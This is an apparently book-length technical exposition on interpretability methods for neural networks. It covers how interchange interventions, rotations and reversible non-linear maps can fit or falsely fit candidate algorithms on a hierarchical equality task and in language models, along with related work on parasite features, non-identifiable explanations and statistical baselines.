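
1. The possible inputs are countable, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer, which means that some state of the layer makes the network choose that answer without a tie.
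4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

A layer with two dimensions illustrates why the theorem holds. We number the inputs and choose a map that sends the layer's state on input n to the point (n, n), which is possible because no two inputs share a state. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable and leave the second unassigned. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, and the input determines the variable's value, so we can translate the first coordinate into that value.

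Let (B, B, C, D) be input 5 and (A, A, C, C) be input 8. Swapping the first coordinate from input 8 into input 5 gives the point (8, 5). No input produces this point, so we can choose which state of the layer the inverse map returns for it. After this swap, the left-relation algorithm outputs False and the first-object algorithm outputs True, so for each algorithm's map we choose a state from which the network gives that algorithm's output. We do the same for every other pair of inputs. The two finished maps agree on every state that an input produces and differ only in the states they assign to mixed points such as (8, 5).

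At least one state leads to the required answer, and because the network's output changes continuously, all states close enough to it lead to the same answer. This always gives uncountably many states to choose from, which is enough because there are only countably many mixtures. The full proof constructs such a map for each layer in turn, so it also covers algorithms whose variables lie in different layers.

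The map in this proof is a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, it has 999,000 entries for mixtures, and we filled in each one with the algorithm's answer. The network only has to turn the chosen state into True or False. Limiting the intervention size doesn't rule out such a map, because the proof needs only one dimension per variable.

The second assumption is the most important one for the equality task. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy it almost surely when their weights are random. They also report finding no two inputs with the same state in their trained equality networks. But the hand-built network violates the assumption, because its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). By the earlier argument, no map can then make the first-object algorithm fit that layer. The theorem therefore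 doesn't cover a network that discards the objects once it has compared them.

The first assumption also fails if the objects can be any vectors of real numbers, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge for some networks of this type. This matters less in practice because experiments use finitely many inputs, and the same construction works for those.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Gradient descent may not find it from a limited number of swaps, and a map that fits those swaps may fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states.

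### Three kinds of map on the equality networks

Their experiments test what a search can find in practice. They compared three kinds of map on networks with 16 units per layer, all of which answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable gets whole neurons. The search adds one neuron at a time to each variable, choosing the one that most improves the fit.
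- The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original DAS experiment.
- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, with ten layers and a hidden size of 16.

A RevNet is a neural network that we can run backwards. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we subtract G(a′) from b′ to recover b, and then subtract F(b) from a′ to recover a. F and G don't need to be invertible themselves, so the map can compute complicated functions of the activations and still have an exact inverse.

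The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores of the both-relations and left-relation algorithms fell in the third layer. With the RevNet, both algorithms came close to a perfect IIA in every layer, so IIA no longer distinguishes them from each other, or the first layer from the third.

In the third layer, the map itself performs part of the computation. As shown earlier, the output step that follows this layer can't compare left equality from the source with right equality from the base, so the comparison must happen when the inverse of the RevNet turns the mixed coordinates back into activations. The nearly perfect score shows that the third layer still carries enough information for the map to use, but not that the network compares two stored equalities after that layer.

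This argument doesn't apply to the first layer, because later ReLU layers can make the comparison. Rotations alone were already enough for the both-relations algorithm there.

The first-object algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the RevNet's limited capacity, because the hidden states still seem to encode the first object. If they are right, the algorithm ranks last because of the map's size as well as the network's structure.

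The result is still a little puzzling, because if base and source have no objects in common, a map only has to give every swap the effect of an unequal left pair, without comparing the new first object with anything. Limited capacity may not fully explain the result, as the search may also have missed a map that the RevNet could represent.

### Untrained networks

Geiger and colleagues found no rotation that fitted a small untrained network in the random-weights control described earlier. Sutter and colleagues repeated this control with non-linear maps on untrained networks of only 16 units per layer. Their most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% for the both-relations algorithm in the first layer, with eight dimensions per variable. This was the best of five runs, so a typical run may have done worse, but it is far above chance. Other layers, intervention sizes and algorithms showed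 similar patterns.

A narrow layer therefore protects against false fits only if the map is simple. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores. In the trained network, even a single-layer RevNet did better with a larger hidden size or more dimensions per variable.

These results suggest judging a score by how much training raises it. In the first layer, rotations reach about 0.50 before training and up to 1.00 afterwards. The most complex RevNet exceeds 0.80 before training, so training can add less than 0.20. A high score with a rotation is therefore much better evidence that the network learned something than the same score with a large RevNet.

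An untrained network can't fit any of the candidate algorithms exactly, because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's ordinary answer unchanged, and that answer is wrong half the time. A simple check is therefore to compare IIA with ordinary accuracy. If IIA is clearly higher, the map must be supplying some of the correct answers.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They used the Pythia models, which were released at several sizes and stages of training, and a task called indirect object identification. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

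Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the search could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. The fit was perfect even for models with random weights. The two smallest models fitted less well after training than before, perhaps because their hidden states bunch together along a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

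In the largest model, accuracy began to rise only around training step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One with four layers did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

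### How complex may a map be?

If we allow only linear maps, we may miss a variable that the network uses but stores non-linearly. But if we allow every map, the theorem implies that almost every algorithm fits. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They know of no principled way to choose maps that are complex enough to find the variables the network uses but too simple to create ones it doesn't.

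In the Pythia results, the scores of linear maps rose and fell with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as favouring linear maps, but say that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes gave an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information, while a complex one may memorise the answers. Attempted remedies included measuring how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, none of them settled the question. They recommend deciding case by case. They consider linear maps reasonable if there is reason to expect the network to encode the variable linearly. Otherwise,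 they say, the experimenter has to examine the trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

For the equality task, this advice means using rotations as the main test of the first layer. The both-relations algorithm already fits there, so a more flexible map has little left to explain. Rotations give low scores in the second and third layers, where a RevNet can show whether the information is still present. But we can't tell from the RevNet's fit which algorithm the network uses to process that information.

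### Do new inputs expose a bad map?

A natural reply to the theorem is that a lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. When the names in the test set were different from those in the training set, the learned map had a low IIA. The earlier perfect scores therefore depended on the particular names and don't show that the map had found a general variable for name order.

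On the equality task, however, the non-linear maps kept their high scores on swaps that the search had not used. If the experimenters drew new random vectors for the test, almost every object in it was new, much like a new name, so the maps must have learned something more general than a table of objects. But the general rule may be in the maps themselves, so this doesn't yet mean that they found a variable the network uses.

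A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds copies of the four objects and one further number, s, which is 0 on every ordinary input. The later layers give the correct answer when s is 0 and the opposite answer when s is 1 or −1. In this layer, the network has not compared anything. A reversible map can now replace s with

s′ = s + e,

where e is 1 if the first two objects are equal and 0 if they are not, and leave everything else unchanged. On ordinary inputs, s′ therefore equals left equality. When we swap s′ from a source into a base and undo the map, we get

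s = e(source) − e(base).

If left equality is the same in both inputs, s is 0 and the answer doesn't change. If it differs, s is 1 or −1 and the answer is reversed. Both results are what the left-relation algorithm requires, so its IIA is 1.00 with an intervention size of 1, for old and new objects.

In this example, the map makes the comparison, because F in a RevNet can learn to test whether two vectors match. The map fits new objects because the rule it learned is correct, not because the network has computed left equality. A test with new objects can therefore rule out a map that has memorised its data, but not one that has learned to do part of the task.

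Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy wouldn't help here either, since the network solves the task. It is more useful to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network with random weights. If the map fits that network too, the map itself probably accounts for much of the score. The experimenter can also check whether s ever changes on ordinary inputs. In the example it never does, so the swap works through a part of the layer that is normally inactive.

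### An earlier dispute about inactive directions

A linear map can't test whether two vectors are equal, but it can exploit an inactive direction in a similar way. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* The illusion combines two perpendicular directions, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but has the same value on every ordinary input. Swapping along a direction between the two changes the output, although neither direction carries the variable from the input to the output by itself.

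For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 0 on all ordinary inputs, and later layers use it. The second is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but no later layer uses it. The base state is (0, −1) and the source state is (0, 1). Suppose we give the base state the source state's value along the diagonal, which weights both units equally. The base state becomes (1, 0). The first unit is now 1, so the output may change, even though that unit carries no information about the statement on ordinary inputs.

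Wu and colleagues replied in the same year. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply in *Parasite Features*, a network may well store a real variable along a direction that lies partly in the part of the layer that later layers ignore. So an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it changes this ignored part. Geiger co-authored both the original paper and the reply.

Changing the first unit in the example illustrates the reply. Suppose it also takes the values 1 and −1, always in agreement with the second. The network now stores the variable along the diagonal, though later layers still read only the first unit. Swapping along the diagonal turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), an ordinary state of the network. The ignored unit takes part in this swap as it did before, but the fit is genuine, so using an ignored unit isn't a problem in itself. The first case is suspicious because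 the unit that later layers read doesn't vary with the statement.

### Parasite features

Parasite features make the problem more general. They can appear when a linear map joins two directions that the network doesn't connect. One is a *discriminative direction*, which clearly separates two groups of inputs. The other is a *steering direction*, along which a large enough push changes the output predictably. Unlike in Makelov's illusion, the network may use the discriminative direction for another purpose, the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, and the two directions don't have to be perpendicular.

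A formula in the proof shows why linear maps differ in how easily they produce such features. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map has the effect

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The swap measures the difference between source and base along the direction r, then adds that difference to the base along the direction w. With a general linear map, r and w can differ as long as r · w = 1, but a rotation requires them to be the same unit vector.

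A general linear map can therefore read along the discriminative direction and write as large a change as needed along the steering direction. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference from one direction to a perpendicular one, whatever the intervention size. This is why the rotation in the earlier example of gender and verb number moved the verb only to the boundary.

Rotations are safer, but still vulnerable if the two groups lie far enough apart. Sutter and colleagues prove one theorem for general linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations. Both theorems require the inputs within a group to lie close enough together that swapping two of them doesn't also change the output.

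The proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, which the listed assumptions don't require. If the network gives a different answer on some of these inputs, an exact fit is impossible, for the same reason as in untrained networks.

### Two case studies and two further tests

The experiments on parasite features concern verb agreement, addition and sentiment, not the hierarchical equality task. In each experiment, the search added a linear map on two of the rotated dimensions and swapped one of them. Using only two dimensions makes the result easy to draw as a plane.

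In the agreement study, the invented algorithm chooses a singular verb after a male subject and a plural verb after a female subject, although all the subjects are singular. The search used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing, and the effect in Pythia-1B was strongest in layer 4. On an ordinary sentence about a woman, the model still gives the singular verb a higher probability, so comparing the algorithm with the model's ordinary answers would show that it isn't an exact fit.

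In the same study on two other models, the advantage of rotations wasn't reliable. In Qwen2-1.5B, the swap made the target verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the original one with the added linear map, and about 8 times with a rotation alone, at the best layer for each. In GPT-2 Medium, it was about 12 times with the linear map and 13 with a rotation alone, so the rotation's effect was no smaller. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may be finding parasite features in that model, but leave the question open.

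Checking the model's ordinary answers gives less reason to dismiss the addition study, because Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of the sums right. In the study's swaps, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11, for instance, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. The search used 34,400 pairs of sums for training and 1,000 for testing, and it found the plane that controlled the tens digit in layer 20.

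Removing that plane lowered the accuracy slightly, to 98.8%. In a control, removing random planes left the accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The plane that the search found may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but clearly not as much as a plane that carries the 1 in every sum that needs it.

A further test gives stronger evidence against the plane. Sutter and colleagues repeated the search with the same distinction, between sums with and without a carry, but tried to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The search succeeded every time, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Adding 3 to a sum because the ones digits produced a carry serves no purpose in addition. The search can evidently attach the carry distinction to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 is little evidence that the model carries a 1 in this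 way.

The sentiment test shows that testing on new words doesn't expose such features either. The model reads a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and then completes a statement about its sentiment. The search trained a map under which entertainment nouns lead to "positive" and food nouns to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. The training and test sets shared no nouns or adjectives, yet swapping the topic on the test words made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. Testing on names absent from training had exposed the non-linear map for indirect object identification, but a parasite feature can pass this kind of test when it relies on a real distinction, such as food versus entertainment, that extends to new words.

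### Mapping the effect of an intervention

Sutter and colleagues also propose a way to tell parasite features from genuine ones. They move inputs to many points in the plane found by the search, record how the output changes at each point, and mark where the ordinary inputs lie. In the agreement and addition studies, the ordinary inputs separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. For comparison, they trained a map on real agreement, in which the subject's number determines the verb's, and found that singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced verbs of the same number.

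An experimenter could draw the same picture for the equality task. In the first layer of the 16-unit network of 2023, two dimensions for each equality were nearly enough, so the dimensions for left equality form a plane. The answer depends on both pairs, so the experimenter would need one picture for bases with an equal right pair and another for bases with an unequal one. If the network really represents left equality in this plane, ordinary inputs with an equal left pair should lie where the network answers True in the first picture and False in the second, and those with an unequal left pair should lie where it gives the opposite answers. If the swaps instead work by pushing the layer into states far from any that ordinary inputs produce, most ordinary inputs in each picture would lie together in a region where the answer doesn't depend on their position.

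## Must there be one right algorithm?

The equality experiments tested a few hand-picked candidate algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to try almost every candidate, to see whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations of networks.

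### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their first example is a network with two binary inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which is True if exactly one input is True. They wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then tried every assignment of groups of neurons to those gates. Both algorithms fitted with an IIA of 1.00, under a combined total of 159 mappings, not counting those that are only narrower versions of others.

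They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret each as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

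Training one network on several gates at once lowered both counts, and the decrease was significant up to four gates, possibly because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of fitting algorithms only modestly. Some untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training is not the source of the problem.

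### Are they all different explanations?

The test does reject most candidates. For a second XOR network with the same layer sizes, Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas and find that only four fit, with twelve mappings in total. The two shortest are

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)).

The first formula is True if the inputs are not both True and at least one is. The second is True unless both inputs are True or neither is. Each variable in one formula is the negation of a variable in the other, and the mappings use the same neurons. The two formulas therefore differ only in which state of a neuron we call True. The two longer formulas are related in the same way, so counting renamed versions as one reduces the four algorithms to two and the twelve mappings to six.

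The remaining two algorithms predict different outputs under an intervention. The longer algorithm computes the same result as the shorter one, then uses a second neuron to check again that A ∨ B is True. Both can be mapped onto the network so that the same neuron holds ¬(A ∨ B). If we replace that neuron's value on the input (0, 0) with its value on (0, 1), the shorter algorithm outputs True, while the longer one still outputs False because the second neuron hasn't changed.

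The network can give only one answer for this swap, so the two mappings can't both be perfect if both are scored on it. But a mapping can, by definition, leave some activation values unassigned, so the two may have been scored on different swaps. In that case, each describes the network only for some activations, and the count overstates how many complete descriptions fit.

The definition of incompatibility is also broad. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they serve the same goal and simplify the network by the same strategy, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This makes the both-relations and left-relation algorithms incompatible, although the second is just the first with a variable removed. Explanations that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network need not conflict either, because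 a network can store the same value twice.

### From XOR to hierarchical equality

The hierarchical equality task ends in a negated XOR, which compares left equality with right equality. The both-relations algorithm treats this comparison as one step, whereas the formulas for XOR break it into smaller ones.

In the hand-built network, the second hidden layer has one unit that is 1 when only the right pair is equal and another that is 1 when only the left pair is equal. We could propose an algorithm that stores these two facts and answers True if neither holds. If we replace the first unit's value in the base with its value from the source, the network agrees with this algorithm in 240 of the 256 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 0.94. Leaving the answer unchanged would score 0.69. They disagree when both of the base's pairs are unequal and only the right pair of the source is equal.

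This algorithm competes with other ways of comparing the two equalities, but not with the both-relations algorithm, which fits one layer earlier and doesn't specify how the equalities are compared. The counts for XOR therefore suggest that the last step can be broken down in many ways, but they don't show that the choice between the both-relations and left-relation algorithms is equally open.

A numerical comparison would be misleading for other reasons too. A gate with two binary inputs has only four possible inputs and sixteen combinations of base and source, so an algorithm can pass by matching very few cases, whereas the equality experiments used random objects and many thousands of swaps. The XOR searches also assigned whole neurons, while DAS can choose any rotation. Rotating the dimensions for left equality among themselves leaves the swap unchanged, so there would be infinitely many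 perfect rotations, and counting them would not show how many explanations there are.

### Is it enough that an explanation works?

One response to the XOR counts is that we don't need a unique explanation. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good if it serves a stated purpose. If two explanations both let us predict and change a network's behaviour, we can use either. Méloux and colleagues see this idea in the dispute about inactive directions, where defenders of DAS argued in part that its explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation.

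The both-relations and left-relation algorithms suit this view well. If we want to make the network treat an unequal left pair as equal, we can use either algorithm to choose the swap, and we will make the same swap and predict the same result. If we want to control the right pair too, we can work out what to swap only from the both-relations algorithm. We can prefer it for that purpose without calling the left-relation algorithm false.

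But control can be easy to get. In the addition study described earlier, a search could find interventions that made a carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, although most of these effects are useless for addition. Such control may be enough for an experimenter who only wants to change the output, but it explains little about why the model gets ordinary sums right, because the intervention may work through a route that the model doesn't use for them.

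A pragmatist can reply that this is a different purpose and needs a different test, such as removing the direction and checking whether the model can still add. That seems right, but then "useful" is not a criterion until we specify the purpose. For the equality networks, we would have to say whether we want to control answers, predict errors or find out what the first layer has computed.

### Can descriptions at different levels all be right?

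Philosophers of science have long accepted that one system can have several good explanations, which can address different questions or include different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out this harmless variety by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplifying the network. But they left the number of variables open, so their candidate algorithms can still differ in how much detail they include.

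This response resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two algorithms. If the both-relations algorithm fits the network exactly, removing right equality gives another exact description, which is less detailed but equally correct. The left-relation and right-relation algorithms can both be right for the same reason.

Adding or removing detail can't settle the conflicts described earlier, such as whether the first layer has already compared the third and fourth objects. Those conflicts are about what a particular layer contains.

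Méloux and colleagues also compare their results to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations of networks may be underdetermined in the same way. On the equality task, the closer parallel is between the left-and-answer and both-relations algorithms, because an invertible recoding turns one into the other. The left-relation algorithm has one variable fewer, so it isn't a recoding of either.

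### Must an explanation cover the whole network?

Another option is to make the test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for all the states of the network and justify leaving anything out. They attribute this requirement to causal abstraction, but it would be an addition to the usual test, because the definition Geiger and colleagues use lets an alignment leave units unassigned. In the hand-built network, for instance, no part of the both-relations algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

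In the 16-unit network at size 8, the both-relations algorithm accounts for all sixteen dimensions of the first layer, while the left-relation algorithm accounts for only eight. But we can extend the left-relation algorithm with a variable that holds the third and fourth objects and assign that variable the other eight dimensions. Both algorithms then cover the whole layer, so coverage no longer favours the both-relations algorithm.

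The extension is useful because it specifies what the other dimensions contain, which the left-relation algorithm did not. They contain two objects according to the extended version and a truth value according to the both-relations algorithm. Swapping only some of these dimensions could distinguish the two, as in the BERT experiment, but the published test on the equality networks covers only left equality.

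A preference for simplicity is less helpful. Méloux and colleagues note that it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one. Which of our two algorithms is simpler also depends on what we count. The left-relation algorithm has fewer variables than the both-relations algorithm, but its last step is more complex because it has to compare two objects and then compare the result with left equality.

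Vilas and colleagues propose judging explanations by several criteria together, as cognitive neuroscientists do. This could make an explanation more trustworthy, but if two explanations agree wherever both make predictions, more criteria of the same kind won't distinguish them.

### Which algorithm predicts new behaviour?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues judge explanations largely by how well they predict new behaviour because, they argue, researchers rarely want to explain only one fixed system with one fixed set of inputs and outputs. Researchers see a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do on other inputs or after more training. The task may also be open-ended.

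Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. Suppose we explain this by saying the child uses the both-relations algorithm. If the child can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to recognise whether the arrows match and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable for the second pair represents sameness only within a limited domain, if at all.

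Some evidence suggests that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate causal variables that helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price, which might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, lies between two numbers. Roughly, models succeeded when they matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

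This criterion can eliminate candidates, such as the regrouped algorithms for binary inputs. On the input (0, 1, ½, ½), the hand-built network correctly outputs False, while an algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth returns True.

Testing a network on new objects can't separate the both-relations algorithm from the left-relation algorithm, because they give the same answer on every input. It may, however, show that the network follows neither. For example, on the input (−1, 1, 0, 0.01), both pairs are unequal, so the correct answer is True, but the hand-built network outputs 0.0001, which means False. On (0, 0.5, 0, 0.01), it correctly outputs True. Left equality is False in both cases and the right pair is the same, so neither algorithm explains why the answers differ. The network is sensitive to the size of the left difference, which both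 algorithms ignore.

Further learning is a more promising way to choose between them. Suppose we keep the first layer fixed and train a small new output on the question "Are the third and fourth objects equal?" If the layer already encodes right equality in a simple form, a few examples should be enough, and the new output should work for unfamiliar objects. If the layer only encodes the two objects, the new output has to learn to compare them. The both-relations algorithm implies fast learning if we also restrict how the layer encodes its variables, while the left-relation algorithm implies nothing about its speed. The new output would have to be small, since a large one could learn the comparison itself. None of the equality experiments described here included this test.

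That restriction also matters to Geiger and colleagues, because they expect an algorithm that fits only through a very complicated map to be a poor guide to new behaviour. For a pair of arrows to have the right effect, the system must put "same" or "different" where the rest of the algorithm reads it. This is more likely if the system's own later stages use that variable. Geiger and colleagues add that different kinds of system may need different restrictions.

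### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false positives, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data.

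On this view, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the network. An experimenter first makes three choices: a probability distribution μ over the questions, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then its average over the questions q,

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences we agreed to ignore. IIA equals 1 − L in the special case where the questions are equally likely interchange interventions, the explanations are alignments with an algorithm, and D counts mismatches.

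If several explanations share the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them. More data of the same kind makes each error estimate more precise but can't break the tie, though more varied questions sometimes can.

For example, a network might copy its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change any output. If we judge explanations only by whether the remaining circuit gives the right outputs, then A alone, B alone, and both together are equally good. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A alone and B alone tied. Because the two units are symmetrical, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

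Now suppose we also set individual units. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. The explanation with only A fails in the same way when we set B to 1. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result correctly. In general, when some explanation fits exactly, adding tests can rule out tied explanations but cannot add new ones.

We can apply the same method to a network that exactly fits the both-relations algorithm. In the circuit example, an explanation treats any unit it leaves out as having no effect. If we read the equality algorithms in this way, the left-relation algorithm predicts that swapping right equality never changes the answer. With balanced and independent pairs, the scores are as follows:

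| Swaps in the test | Both-relations | Left-relation | Right-relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left equality only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Right equality only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The both-relations and left-relation algorithms tie when the test includes only left swaps, but the both-relations algorithm wins when it includes both kinds of swap. The symmetry argument applies here too, because a preference that treats the two pairs alike can't justify choosing the left-relation algorithm over the right-relation algorithm, though it could justify choosing the both-relations algorithm over either.

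But this result depends on treating an algorithm as predicting no effect from any intervention it doesn't describe, which causal abstraction doesn't do. Whether the evidence identifies one algorithm therefore depends partly on how we interpret the algorithms. Right swaps refute "left-relation" if it means that nothing in the layer except left equality affects the answer, but it remains true if it only describes what left equality does.

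The paper also turns the comparison with random-weight networks, described earlier, into a statistical test. If we analyse B such networks and b of them score at least as high as the trained one, the estimated p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, because if none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than chance. But no layer's result was significant when compared with those from 100 randomly reinitialised versions of the model.

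Rotations would probably pass this test easily in the first layer of the equality networks, and even the RevNet might, because both scored higher after training. Passing would show that training affected the fit. It would not show which of two nested algorithms to prefer, because a network trained to fit the both-relations algorithm would beat random networks on both algorithms.

This approach is compatible with the idea that a network has one true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes in such an algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. In reply to the pragmatic view, it argues that even a test of usefulness can produce false discoveries if nobody compares the result with a suitable baseline.

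### Do two networks share an algorithm?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set aside the question of whether there is one right algorithm and ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without specifying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

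The test starts from two networks and makes variants of each by changing parts that don't contribute to the task. If the two networks share an interpretation, each network's internal activations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The test measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if the two sets of variants are indistinguishable and near 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more than the other network.

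They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six interpretations, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same interpretation. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also showed that some different interpretations are more alike than others.

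On indirect object identification, congruity was high among GPT-2 models and among Pythia models of different sizes. Average congruity between the two families was only 0.13, which agrees with earlier circuit studies that found the two families solve the task differently. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

As shown earlier, every network that exactly fits the both-relations algorithm also fits the left-relation algorithm, but in chain networks the reverse is guaranteed only if we don't limit the intervention size. Under the principle, the two algorithms are therefore compatible but not equivalent with a limit, and equivalent for chain networks without one. So the answer again depends on the alignments we allow, which Sun and Toneva build into their definition.

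The practical test would probably be more discriminating. The left-relation algorithm fits both a network whose first layer holds both truth values and one whose first layer holds left equality and two objects. But no linear map can turn two arbitrary objects into a truth value for whether they match, so the two networks' activations should look different and congruity should be low. The method could therefore show that two equality networks differ in a way the left-relation algorithm doesn't capture, although somebody would still have to find out what the difference is. It could also help establish whether the networks trained in 2023 and 2025 solve the task in the same way.

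### Learning the algorithm instead of proposing it

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level system instead of relying on hand-written candidates. This needs strong assumptions, because without them many high-level models explain the same measurements equally well.

Saulus and colleagues mainly assume that a small number of hidden factors stand between groups of low-level variables. All the variables that feed into a factor affect the same later variables through it. The table of 0s and 1s that records the connections between variables therefore has a low rank, meaning it can be built from a few blocks, one for each factor. The researchers prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the system.

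An *anchor* assumption makes the factors unique, apart from simple changes of labels and values. It requires each factor to have at least one variable that feeds only into that factor and at least one that depends only on it. Nobody needs to know in advance which variables these are.

The hand-built network meets both conditions between its two hidden layers. These are the connections:

| Unit in the first hidden layer | To the 1st unit | To the 2nd unit | To the 3rd unit | To the 4th unit |
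|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two factors account for the whole table. One depends on h₁ and h₂ and affects the first three units, and the other depends on h₃ and h₄ and affects the first, second and fourth. The third unit depends only on the first factor, and the fourth only on the second, so these two units can serve as anchors. The factors carry the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, which are 0 if the left and right pairs, respectively, are equal. The two variables of the both-relations algorithm therefore follow from the wiring, although nobody proposed that algorithm. A model with only left equality would leave out connections that the network has.

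This works because the network was built with clear groups of connections. In an ordinary trained network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the table contains only 1s and a single factor accounts for all of it. That factor would hold the entire state of the layer, and the learned high-level model would be a chain with one variable per layer. To find left and right equality in the networks of 2023, the method would first have to ignore weak connections or rotate the layers, and choosing the rotation would bring back the problem that DAS tries to solve.

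Learning the model still requires assumptions. The low-rank and anchor conditions replace the short list of candidates. They may be easier to justify for some systems, but if they are false, the factors are no longer guaranteed to be unique.

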